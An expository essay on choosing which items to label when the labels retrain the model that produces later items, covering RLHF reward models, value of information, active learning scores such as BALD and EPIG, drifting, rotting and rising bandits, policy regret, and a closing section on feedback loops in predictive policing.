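# Allocating labels when the labels change the model that produces the next items

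## How labels are allocated, and where the assumption of a fixed source enters

A label is a person's judgement on an item, and label allocation is the problem of choosing which items to label when there are far too many to label them all. A health agency faces this problem when it picks which survey to fund, an advertiser when it picks which advert to test, and a machine-learning team when it picks which examples to send to human reviewers. Research on such choices goes back to the 1930s, and most of the resulting methods assume that the items keep coming from the same source during labelling. This assumption holds well enough for a stack of archived X-rays, but it fails when the labels train the system that produces the next items.

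A company might use a language model to answer customers' questions. Its experts can review 300 of the many thousands of answers each week, and engineers retrain the model on their verdicts every weekend. The next week's answers therefore come from a slightly different model. The experts' choice of which 300 answers to review changes the answers available the following week, how far they can trust their estimates of the model's weak spots, and how much another verdict would help.

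The model in this example is a policy, the general word for whatever produces the outputs or actions that await labels. The item distribution is the set of probabilities with which different items reach the reviewers. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the arrangement in two short expressions:

$$x_i \sim \pi_\theta, \qquad y_i = f(\mathcal{H}, x_i, \epsilon_i)$$

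An item $x_i$ comes from the policy $\pi$ with its current parameters $\theta$. The feedback $y_i$ depends on the human $\mathcal{H}$, the item and some random noise $\epsilon_i$. Whenever training changes $\theta$, the next items come from a different source.

### Where each method assumes a fixed source

In a bandit problem, named after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit", a gambler faces several machines ("arms") with unknown average payouts and must split a limited number of plays between finding the best machine and using it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the subject to 1933 and gives medical trials as its original application. For the company, an arm could be a kind of answer, a play could be a batch of those answers reviewed by its experts, and the reward could be the improvement that follows.

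The standard measure of success is regret, the reward lost compared with always playing the best arm. Over $T$ rounds, with $\mu(a)$ the mean reward of arm $a$ and $\mu^*$ the highest of these means,

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

If two arms have average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and the learner spends 30 of 100 rounds on the worse one, the regret is 60 − 57 = 3. The assumption of a fixed source enters through $\mu(a)$, which has no time index, so an arm's average reward is the same in round 1 and round 100. Slivkins lists this among the model's essential assumptions and describes looser versions, such as rewards that follow a random walk or that may change only a little per round. *Optimism in the Face of Ambiguity Principle for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) also covers rewards that depend on the arms already chosen. When rewards change, playing one arm throughout may be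 strictly worse than switching, so the best single arm is a weak benchmark. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with the best choice in each round.

Value-of-information analysis starts from a decision and works out how much better it would be with more data. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), in *Value of Information*, credit Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) with setting out the ideas. The central quantity is the expected value of sample information:

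$$\mathrm{EVSI}(y) = E_\theta[L(d^*,\theta)] - E_y\big[E_{\theta|y}[L(d^*_y,\theta)]\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the unknown facts, $L$ is the loss, $d^*$ is the best decision on present knowledge, and $d^*_y$ is the best decision after seeing the data $y$. The analyst subtracts the cost of the data to get the net benefit and looks for the sample size that maximizes it.

Suppose the experts want to estimate the model's error rate on one kind of question, consider every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and measure loss as squared error. Without any labels, their expected loss is the variance, 1/12 or about 0.083. One label reduces this loss by 0.028 and ten labels reduce it by 0.069, so the last nine together reduce it by only about one and a half times as much as the first.

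The same $\theta$ appears in both terms of the formula. *Evaluating the relative contribution of data sources in a Bayesian analysis* (2020) describes a related restriction in the standard approach, where the decision maker uses the same prior and model to plan a study and to analyse it. This is reasonable for HIV prevalence in London, which Jackson and colleagues studied, because a survey leaves the number of infections roughly unchanged. The experts' ten labels, by contrast, are used to retrain the model, so by the time anyone acts on the estimated error rate, the model it describes has been replaced.

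Machine-learning teams more often use an acquisition score, a number that ranks the candidate items for labelling. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, describe the usual loop: take the item with the highest score from a pool, obtain its label, update the model, repeat. Many scores try to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more labels could remove, and to leave out noise in the labels themselves. A common way to estimate it is to train several models (an ensemble) and see where they disagree. The best-known score of this type, BALD, is

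$$\mathrm{BALD}(x) = E_{p(\theta)}\big[H[p(y|x)] - H[p(y|x,\theta)]\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If one model gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each model alone has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The score is 0.53. If both models give 50%, the score is zero: they agree that the verdict is a coin toss, and labelling the item would not settle anything between them.

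BALD contains no item distribution at all. Bickford Smith and colleagues construct a case in which the labels yield unlimited information about the model's parameters and almost none about the predictions of interest. In their experiments, a bigger pool made BALD's results worse, because it held more obscure items for the score to pick out. Their alternative, EPIG, measures how much a label would tell the model about a randomly drawn target item:

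$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = E_{p_*(x_*)}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big]$$

The source of future items is now written explicitly as $p_*(x_*)$, and someone has to specify it. When nothing better is available, people usually sample from the pool. For a policy in training, the right $p_*$ is the distribution of answers that the next policy will give, and no samples from it exist yet.

Fixed pools are still used. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) presents an algorithm that chooses which states to label in a dataset collected by an earlier policy. The goal is to train the best possible new policy, but the new policy's actions are never added to the pool.

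### From labels to a new policy

Three hundred verdicts a week are too few to score every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore often fit a reward model, which learns from human labels to score outputs and then takes the human's place while the policy trains. The labels are usually preference labels, judgements of which of two outputs is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the standard link between scores and preferences, the Bradley–Terry formula:

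$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward $r$ is a score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. When two answers score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one wins 73% of the time, and when they score the same, each wins half the time. These rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them.

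The formula is also relevant to choosing which comparison to label. In the linear version of the model, the information from a comparison scales with $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, other things being equal. This factor is 0.25 for an even match and 0.048 when one answer has a 95% chance of winning, about a fifth as much. Liu and colleagues' general selection rule picks the comparison $q$ with the highest acquisition score $A_t(q)$ from a pool $\mathcal{C}_t$. The time index lets the pool change, but the rule still ranks comparisons by their usefulness to the current model.

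Training then adjusts the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from a reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \; E\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is the KL divergence, $\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$, which measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two are identical, and $\tau$ sets how heavily it is penalized. A large $\tau$ slows the change in the item distribution but also slows improvement. As Liu and colleagues point out, classical ranking models compare a fixed collection of items with unchanging scores, but here the policy keeps generating new items, and a reward model can lose accuracy as the policy changes.

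### An invented example with two kinds of answer

In this made-up example, the company's model gives short replies (kind A) 80% of the time and long worked explanations (kind B) 20% of the time. The experts can label one batch of answers. Labeling a batch of A would cut the error rate on A by 5 percentage points, while labeling a batch of B would cut the error rate on B by 10. The value of the batch is the reduction in error rate multiplied by that kind's share of the model's answers.

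| | Share now | Value now | Share after training | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on A (5-point cut) | 80% | 4.0 | 30% | 1.5 |
| Labels on B (10-point cut) | 20% | 2.0 | 70% | 7.0 |

On today's mix, the batch should go to A, but once training has moved the mix to 30% A and 70% B, it should have gone to B. The ranking changes when A's share falls below two thirds.

Even an expert who is certain that the mix will change needs to know roughly when, in order to choose between A and B. Suppose the improvement lasts ten weeks and the mix changes abruptly during that time. If the change comes after week 7, labels on A yield 4.0 a week for seven weeks and 1.5 a week for three, a total of 32.5, against 35 for labels on B. If it comes after week 8, labels on A yield 35, against 30 for labels on B.

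The KL divergence of the new mix from the old is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. The mix has changed a good deal, but the divergence gives no information about which kind should now get the labels.

One correction is importance weighting, which weights each old item by the ratio of its probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old. Each old label on A gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each on B gets 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. If the experts had labelled 300 answers in the old proportions, 240 of A and 60 of B, the reweighted set would match the new mix. It would also be noisier, because the 60 B labels would carry 70% of the weight. By the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 300 labels would be equivalent to about 117 equally weighted ones. If the new policy has begun to produce a third kind of answer that the old one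 never gave, reweighting can't account for it, because none of the old labels cover it.

### Items, uncertainty estimates and the worth of a label

The change of mix in the example is a subpopulation shift, the term *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses for a change in the proportions of different groups. The shift is mild because an A answer that was correct before is still correct. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates covariate shift, in which only the features of the items change, from concept shift, in which the relation between features and outcomes also changes. If the company rewrote its refund rules, old verdicts on refund answers would be wrong, and reweighting by frequency would not correct them.

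Uncertainty estimates can go out of date even while the old labels stay correct. An ensemble's disagreement reflects the data its members have seen, so members with the same gap in their data may agree about a new kind of answer and all be wrong. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026), for example, uses about 16 sampled responses per prompt to predict how a policy will react to a changed reward model. When the change lowered the reward for a behaviour the policy already showed often, the policy moved further from its starting point, and a 30-step trial run ranked such changes wrongly. The paper recommends tracking the KL divergence and recomputing the estimates at a checkpoint. Similarly, the system in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) includes a model trained on human critiques, and this model needs updating during training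 because the outputs it scores shift.

Such decay is not inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) checked a reward's stated probabilities against an answer key on 25,600 samples per run, all drawn from the policy as it changed. The average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy, known as expected calibration error, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge. The result comes from 100 training steps on a small model and questions with known answers, so it is weak evidence about long runs on matters of taste. It shows that a team can measure whether its estimates have become less accurate, if it has some trustworthy labels on current outputs.

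The value of a label can change even when the team knows the mix and its uncertainty exactly. In the example with shares of 30% and 70%, if earlier labels had already fixed most of what was wrong with B, another batch might cut its errors by only 2 points instead of 10. Labels on B would then be worth 1.4 and labels on A 1.5, so A would again be the better choice. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports a real case in which much of the feedback was of little use. In 57% of the training groups, the policy's eight answers to a question were all right or all wrong, which left almost no usable signal for improving the policy. Which questions produce such uniform results depends on how good the policy currently is.

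The refresh interval is therefore also a decision. Casper and colleagues note that collecting fresh preference labels too often wastes the information in the existing ones, while waiting too long lets the policy reach regions where the reward model is unreliable. They suggest KL divergence and ensemble disagreement as possible warning signs.

### Outside drift and self-induced drift

Items and rewards also change for reasons unrelated to the learner. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a crash-prediction system trained only on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The system did not cause the snow, so this is outside drift. If the system warns drivers and they avoid crashes, its warnings have changed the data, so the drift is self-induced. As this example suggests, self-induced drift can be what the designers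 wanted.

*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) defines the next state of the environment as a function $F(\theta_t, u_t, \eta_t)$ of its present state $\theta_t$, the learner's action $u_t$ and outside influences $\eta_t$. If $F$ does not depend on $u_t$, all the drift comes from outside.

Which allocation is better can depend on what causes the shift. Suppose the starting error rates in the invented example are 20% on short replies (A) and 40% on worked explanations (B). In the first case, customers are about to start asking for worked explanations whatever the experts do, so the mix moves to 30% A and 70% B. Labeling B is then the better choice, because it would leave an overall error rate of 27%, compared with 32.5% for labeling A.

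Now suppose that customers' requests stay the same and the mix moves only if the experts label B, because training on those verdicts makes the model write more worked explanations. Labeling B again leads to an overall error rate of 27%. Labeling A leaves the mix at 80% and 20%, with an error rate of 20%, and labeling nothing gives 24%. On error rate alone, A is now the better choice and B is worse than no labels. (The company might still accept the extra errors if customers find the longer answers more useful.) Under self-induced drift like this, the experts need a separate forecast of the future mix for each allocation they are considering, whereas a single forecast is enough under outside drift.

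Most real settings contain some of each. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time $t$ as a mixture:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

$\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the part of the stream that responds to the deployed model, $P_t$ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and $\alpha_t$ is the share of the stream that comes from $P_t$. If short replies made up 30% of the responsive part of the company's stream and 80% of the outside part, and the two parts were the same size, short replies would be 55% of what reached the experts.

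A larger share of outside data has mixed effects. Lee and Zrnic prove that repeated retraining on the latest data can keep up with the changing environment as long as the data do not react too strongly to the model. If at least half the mixture always comes from outside, the guarantee allows a reaction twice as strong. But it weakens as the outside data change faster, because retraining cannot stop that change.

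The company can't tell from a record of the changing mix alone how much of the change its own model updates caused. To find out, it could keep an old copy of the model running for a small random group of customers. If the answers in that group also drift, something other than the updates is responsible for that drift. Those customers would miss the benefit of the newer model, and the comparison would be less clear if they had learned from the new version what to ask for.

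## Bandits whose rewards drift: when old estimates should be dropped

Suppose the company's customers change what they ask for while its experts are still labelling. The old labels become less relevant every week, but discarding them leaves too few to judge anything by. The learner in a bandit problem must also decide how long to keep using old rewards. The right choice depends on how fast the rewards drift and whether the learner causes the drift.

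### Variation budgets and restarts

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, study $K$ arms over $T$ rounds. The average reward of arm $k$ in round $t$, written $\mu_t^k$, lies between 0 and 1 and may move at any time in any direction. Only the total movement has a limit, the variation budget $V_T$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \max_k \left|\mu_t^k - \mu_{t+1}^k\right| \le V_T$$

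Only the largest change in any arm's mean reward counts toward the budget each round, so if one arm gains 0.1 while another loses 0.3, the round uses 0.3 of the budget. A budget of 1 allows an arm's mean reward to jump from 0 to 1 in one round, or to rise by 0.0001 a round for 10,000 rounds. Algorithms are judged by their worst-case dynamic regret within the budget.

Besbes and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee regret of smaller order than $(KV_T)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With fixed rewards, good methods achieve order $\sqrt{T}$. If the budget $V_T$ stays the same, making the horizon $T$ eight times longer therefore multiplies the unavoidable regret by 4, compared with about 2.8 when rewards are fixed. If $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret, and the average regret per round does not shrink.

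The proof divides the rounds into blocks of length $\Delta$. In each block one arm, picked at random, has an average reward of $1/2 + \varepsilon$ and the others have $1/2$. An average of $\Delta$ rewards is uncertain by roughly $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$, so if $\varepsilon$ is about that size, the learner can't reliably find the better arm before the block ends. It loses about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ per block, or $T/\sqrt{\Delta}$ in all. Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but they also use more of the variation budget $V_T$, since each new block can add $\varepsilon$ of variation. The shortest blocks that fit the budget last about $(T/V_T)^{2/3}$ rounds, which gives a loss of order $V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 1, these blocks would last about 464 rounds, and the better arm would be ahead by 0.046.

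A simple algorithm, Rexp3, matches this rate up to a factor that is logarithmic in the number of arms. It runs a standard bandit method, Exp3, which gives every arm a weight, mostly picks arms in proportion to their weights, and raises the weight of an arm that pays well. Rexp3 erases all the weights and starts again every $\Delta_T$ rounds, where

$$\Delta_T = \left\lceil (K \log K)^{1/3} \left(\frac{T}{V_T}\right)^{2/3} \right\rceil$$

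For two arms and 10,000 rounds, the first factor is 1.115. With a drift budget of 1, the second factor is 464.2, so the algorithm restarts every 518 rounds. With a budget of 10, it restarts every 112 rounds. Increasing the drift budget tenfold therefore shortens the time between restarts by a factor of about 4.6.

This length comes from balancing two costs in the bound on regret:

$$\left(\frac{T}{\Delta_T}+1\right) 2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{\Delta_T K \log K} \; + \; 2\Delta_T V_T$$

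The first term is the cost of learning about the arms again after every restart, and it falls as restarts become rarer. The second is the cost of relying on a single arm throughout a block while the rewards move, and it rises with the length of the block. Putting the two restart lengths into this formula shows what happens when the learner has the wrong budget:

| True budget | Bound if restarting every 518 rounds | Bound if restarting every 112 rounds |
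|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,460 | 3,170 |
| 10 | 11,790 | 5,190 |

Regret can't exceed 10,000 here, so a learner tuned for a drift budget of 1 has no guarantee when the actual budget is 10. Tuning for too much drift raises the bound by less than a third. Even the correctly tuned bounds are loose, since they allow the learner to lose a quarter or half of the maximum reward.

Besbes and colleagues also simulated two arms whose success rates followed opposite sine waves. With a fixed budget of 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{2/3}$. When the budget grew as $\sqrt{T}$, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.92}$, faster than the predicted $T^{0.83}$. The simulations ran for at most 40,000 rounds, which was probably too short for the theoretical rate to appear.

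### Windows, discounting and unknown budgets

A restart discards recent rewards along with old ones. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) describes two common alternatives. A sliding window keeps only the latest $w$ rounds, and discounting gives rewards less weight as they age. With a discount of 0.99 per round, a reward from 100 rounds ago counts for 37% of a new one, and the weights of all the rewards add up to 100 observations.

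Either method trades noise against bias. Suppose an arm's success rate is near one half and rises by 0.001 a round, and the learner observes it every round. The average over a 100-round window lags the present rate by about 0.05 and has a standard error of about 0.05. With a 400-round window, the standard error halves to 0.025, but the lag grows to 0.2. With a 25-round window, the lag falls to 0.013, but the standard error rises to 0.1.

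*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) analyses a windowed method for problems where rewards depend linearly on $d$ features of the action. The method picks the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which is the estimated reward plus a margin for uncertainty. Its regret bound has order $wV_T + dT/\sqrt{w}$, up to logarithmic factors, so the window length $w$, like the restart length, trades error from drift against error from having few observations.

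All these settings depend on $V_T$, which is rarely known in practice. *On Adaptivity in Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization With Bandit Feedback* (Wang, 2022) points out that a wrong value can make regret grow in proportion to $T$. Cheung and colleagues address this with a "bandit over bandit" method, in which an outer bandit algorithm picks a window length for each block of rounds, runs the windowed method with that length, and uses the reward collected to judge the choice. They give a regret of order $T^{3/4}$ for this method and $T^{2/3}$ for a window tuned to a known budget. *Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists the weaker $T^{3/4}$ rate for both.

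*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) achieves the best possible rate without a known budget. Its method, MASTER, runs copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm for randomly scheduled short and long stretches, with the shorter copies interrupting the longer ones. MASTER restarts if a copy earns far more than the current optimistic estimates allow, which suggests that some arm has improved. It also restarts if rewards fall far below those estimates.

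This guarantee has little practical use at ordinary scales. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that neither test can trigger a restart unless the horizon is at least 1.24 billion rounds. At 300 labels a week, the company would take about 80,000 years to reach that horizon. For two arms with the settings that Wei and Luo propose, the minimum is 143 billion rounds, and the regret bound stays above the maximum possible regret until about $4 \times 10^{14}$ rounds. In simulations with abrupt changes, methods that timed their restarts with standard change detection consistently did better than MASTER. Such detectors are well suited to rewards that stay constant between jumps, so this result is weaker evidence about gradual drift.

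Unlike the learner in these bandit models, the company knows when the policy changes, because it retrains its model every weekend, and only has to find out how much it changes.

### Information that expires

Restarts, windows and discounting all improve the estimate of each arm's current average reward. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy argue that a learner should also consider how long a new observation will stay useful, and they use Thompson sampling to show the problem with ignoring this. This popular method draws one plausible set of average rewards from the learner's current beliefs and plays the arm that is best in that draw. The method explores because an uncertain arm sometimes gets a high draw.

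In one example, a coin is known to land heads 99% of the time, and heads pays a dollar. A second coin is equally likely to be one that always lands heads or one that always lands tails, and each round there is a 99% chance that it is replaced with a new coin drawn the same way. One toss reveals which kind the second coin is, but by the next round it has almost certainly been replaced. Thompson sampling still picks the second coin at least 49.5% of the time and earns at most 75 cents a round, while always tossing the first coin earns 99 cents. With many such short-lived coins, only 1% of which always land heads, Thompson sampling earns at most 2 cents a round.

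Predictive sampling instead draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, starting with the next round. It then calculates each arm's expected reward now as if that sequence were the true one, and plays the arm with the highest value. For the short-lived coin, future tosses carry almost no information about the present one, so the value always lies between 0.245 and 0.755, below 0.99. When rewards don't drift, an endless sequence of future rewards reveals each arm's true average, so predictive sampling makes the same choices as Thompson sampling.

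Suppose each arm's average reward drifts around zero and keeps a fraction $\gamma$ of its current value from one round to the next, with $\gamma = 0.9$ for a slow arm and $\gamma = 0.1$ for a fast arm. Before any observation, both averages have a variance of 1, and each observation adds noise with a variance of 1. If the first reward from the slow arm is 1 above expectation, the learner should raise its forecast for the next round by 0.45. If the same happens with the fast arm, the learner should raise its forecast by only 0.05.

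Thompson sampling ignores this difference and draws both values from a distribution with variance 1. Predictive sampling, by the formula in the paper, uses variances of 0.56 for the slow arm and 0.005 for the fast one. Suppose a third arm reliably gives a reward of 0.5. Under Thompson sampling, the draw for either uncertain arm exceeds 0.5 about 31% of the time. Under predictive sampling, the slow arm's draw exceeds 0.5 about 25% of the time and the fast arm's practically never does. When experts are labeling answers, the fast arm might be a kind of answer whose quality changes with every retraining, so a verdict on it is out of date within a week.

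The regret bound for predictive sampling is

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) \le \sqrt{2K\sigma^2\, T \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t}, \qquad \Delta_t = I(R_{t+1:\infty};\, R_t \mid R_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\sigma$ limits the spread of the rewards, and $\Delta_t$ (unrelated to the restart length) is the information about future rewards that round $t$ adds to what past rewards already provide. The benchmark is an oracle that sees all future rewards. When rewards are stationary, the sum of the $\Delta_t$ stays bounded and regret grows as $\sqrt{T}$. Under lasting drift, every round brings something new to learn, so the sum usually grows with $T$, and so does the bound. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy prove that no policy can avoid linear regret in some drifting problems, so good methods differ from bad ones there only in their regret per round.

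In simulations on 15 pairs of arms, with $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.9, predictive sampling collected more reward than Thompson sampling in every pair over 1,000 rounds. It also beat representative restart, window and discounting methods. However, the algorithm received the true drift rates and noise levels in advance. A labelling team would have to estimate them from past data, which is scarce when the model is retrained rapidly.

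### Arms that improve unobserved

Accurate labels reduce the cost of estimating an arm, but they do not help with an arm that nobody has labelled lately. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, separates these two costs. Let $Q$ limit the sum over rounds of the largest reward variance. The best achievable worst-case regret, up to one logarithmic factor, is

$$\min\left\{T,\; K + \sqrt{KQ} + (KQV_TT)^{1/3} + \sqrt{KT}\,\min\{V_T, \sqrt{V_T}\}\right\}$$

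The terms in $Q$ come from noise, and perfect labels would remove them by making $Q$ zero. The last term comes from monitoring and would remain. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and a variation budget of 1, the two noise terms are at most 71 and 368, and the monitoring term is 141 (leaving out constants and logarithms).

An arm that was worse at the start can become the best without any change in the rewards of the arm in use. Suppose the usual arm yields 0.5 per round, and a rival yields 0.4 but may rise to 0.6 at some unknown time. If the learner tries the rival in 1% of 10,000 rounds and it never improves, the learner loses about 10 in reward. If it does improve, the learner takes about 100 rounds on average to notice, and also loses about 10 in that time. Checking in only 0.1% of rounds reduces the first loss to 1 but raises the second to as much as 100.

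Zhang proves that any policy that isn't given the budget must, for some sequence of noise-free rewards, have regret larger than the rate achievable when the budget is known, by a factor of order $(T/K)^{1/4}$. This is a reason for the company to reserve some labels for kinds of answers that the model used to handle badly, even if its experts never make mistakes.

### Policy regret: when the learner's choices cause the drift

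In all these models, the rewards change over time in the same way whatever the learner does. Dynamic regret compares the learner's rewards with those of the best arm at each step. If the learner's choices affect how the rewards change, this benchmark leaves out the rewards that different earlier choices would have produced.

Here is an invented example. Each week the experts label answers of kind A or kind B, and the value of this week's labels depends on which kind they labelled last week:

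| Labelled last week | Value of labelling A now | Value of labelling B now |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

B is worth 0.1 more than A every week. A team that always labels B therefore has no dynamic regret, but it collects a total reward of about 30 over 100 weeks. A team that always labels A has a dynamic regret of about 10 and collects 60 over the same period.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed a measure that ranks these teams correctly. Let $f_t$ be the loss in round $t$, which may depend on all the learner's actions $X_1, \dots, X_t$ so far. Standard regret replaces only the current action with an alternative $y$ and keeps the history that the learner actually produced. Policy regret replaces the whole history:

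$$E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

Always labelling B has a policy regret of about 30, and always labelling A has none. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret, which seems the stricter requirement, implies low standard regret. It does not in this example, because always labelling A has a standard regret of 10. An algorithm can lower its standard regret by repeating an action that makes every alternative look equally bad.

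No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in general. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which one particular first action leads to a loss of 1 in every later round, and any other first action leads to no losses. The learner can't know in advance which action to avoid, and it can't undo its choice. If it picks the bad action with probability one half, its expected policy regret is about $T/2$, although its standard regret is zero.

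Policy regret is easier to limit when losses depend only on the current action and the last $m$ actions. For this case, Arora and colleagues repeat each action for a block of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau$ greater than $m$, and give an ordinary bandit algorithm only the average loss for the block. Choices from earlier blocks affect at most the first $m$ rounds of each block. For a finite set of arms, policy regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ with blocks of order $T^{1/3}$, or about 22 rounds when $T$ is 10,000.

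The remedies for self-induced drift and outside drift can therefore conflict. When outside conditions change fast, the learner should discard old data quickly and switch choices often, but when its own choices take effect slowly, it should hold each one until the effects appear. If the company's model takes a month of retraining to respond to a new allocation, the experts should keep that allocation for more than a month before judging it. The same applies when each arm is a whole model that creates its own data, such as a credit score that loan applicants react to. If customers' requests also change completely within a month, no block length will satisfy both needs.

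### Arms that change only when pulled

In a simpler form of self-induced drift, an arm's reward depends on how often the learner has pulled it. Researchers call such arms "rested" because they change only when pulled. "Restless" arms change whether or not anyone pulls them. Besbes and colleagues trace the term "restless" to Whittle (1988), who studied arms that change at every step according to a known random process.

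*Rotting Bandits* (Levine, Crammer and Mannor, 2017) studies rested arms, whose rewards here fall as they are pulled, and is motivated partly by online advertising and crowdsourcing. The value of labels often falls in this way, because the first batch on a kind of answer fixes the most common mistakes and later batches find fewer. Suppose arm A always pays 0.5, while arm B pays 0.9 on its first pull and 0.1 less on each later one. Over ten rounds, always pulling A earns 5.0 and always pulling B earns 4.5. Pulling B four times and A six times earns 6.0, so the best fixed arm is too weak a benchmark. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) measures regret against the best division of pulls between the arms.

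In that example, a learner who knew the current rewards could take the highest one each time. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that this greedy rule fails when some arms are rested and others restless. Suppose a restless arm gives a reward of 0.8 for the first five rounds and then nothing, and a rested arm gives 0.9 for its first five pulls and then nothing. Over ten rounds, the greedy rule pulls the rested arm first and yields 4.5, because the restless arm gives nothing after round five. Pulling the restless arm first yields 8.5. By the same reasoning, the experts might first label answers about a product that the company will soon withdraw, even if labels on another topic are worth slightly more today, provided the other topic can wait.

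*Rotting Infinitely Many-armed Bandits* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2022) shows that if an arm's mean reward can fall by up to $\rho$ per pull, the worst-case regret has order $\max\{\rho^{1/3}T, \sqrt{T}\}$, even when there are infinitely many arms to switch to. Because of the cube root, a decay of only 0.001 per pull can cause regret on the order of 0.1 per round.

Rising arms have the opposite problem, since they look poor at first but improve with use. Suppose A always pays 0.5, while B starts at 0.1 and gains 0.02 with each pull until it reaches 0.9. B first pays more than A on its 22nd pull, and its average catches up on the 41st. Over 30 rounds, always pulling A earns 15 and always pulling B earns 11.7. Over 100 rounds, A earns 50 and B earns 73.6. The better choice depends on how long the project lasts, and a learner that drops B after ten pulls never reaches its higher rewards. *Thompson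 Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) builds its analysis on this delay, the number of pulls the best arm needs before its average reward overtakes the others'.

The variation in this example also depends on which arms the learner pulls. It is zero if the learner always pulls A and 0.8 if it pulls B often enough, so nobody could set $V_T$ in advance without first deciding on the pulls.

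*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) gives algorithms for rested and restless rising arms, with regret of order $T^{2/3}$ under certain conditions. The guarantees require each gain to be no larger than the one before, so the latest gain limits how much an arm can still improve, and the learner can safely give up on some arms. Without this assumption, an arm's reward might stay flat for a thousand pulls and then jump. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) keeps the assumption but lets a pull of one arm change the rewards of other arms linked to it in a graph. This is closer to the company's situation, because training on verdicts about worked explanations may also change the model's short replies.

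## Predictive policing: patrols that generate their own evidence

Police patrols can cause self-induced drift in crime records even when crime does not change. Officers discover some offences only because they are present, so an area they rarely visit produces few records and looks quiet. If the police plan their next patrols from these records, they may keep returning to the same places. Software that forecasts crime from counts of recorded incidents doesn't divide them by the number of patrols, whereas a bandit algorithm usually avoids this error by dividing each arm's total reward by its number of pulls.

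### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, the best-studied system of this kind, splits a city into squares and forecasts the crime rate in each square $r$ from the times $t_i$ of past incidents there:

$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\omega e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

The square has a background rate $\mu_r$, and every incident temporarily raises the forecast. With $\theta = 0.3$ and $\omega = 0.1$ per day, an incident adds 0.027 to the forecast one day later and 0.0015 after 30 days. The formula comes from research on earthquake aftershocks. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats one explanation of why it suits earthquakes better than crime, which is that seismographs are everywhere and so detect every earthquake.

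Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested the PredPol algorithm on drug offences in Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police recorded about 200 times more drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods than elsewhere. When they ran PredPol on the police records for every day of 2011, it targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

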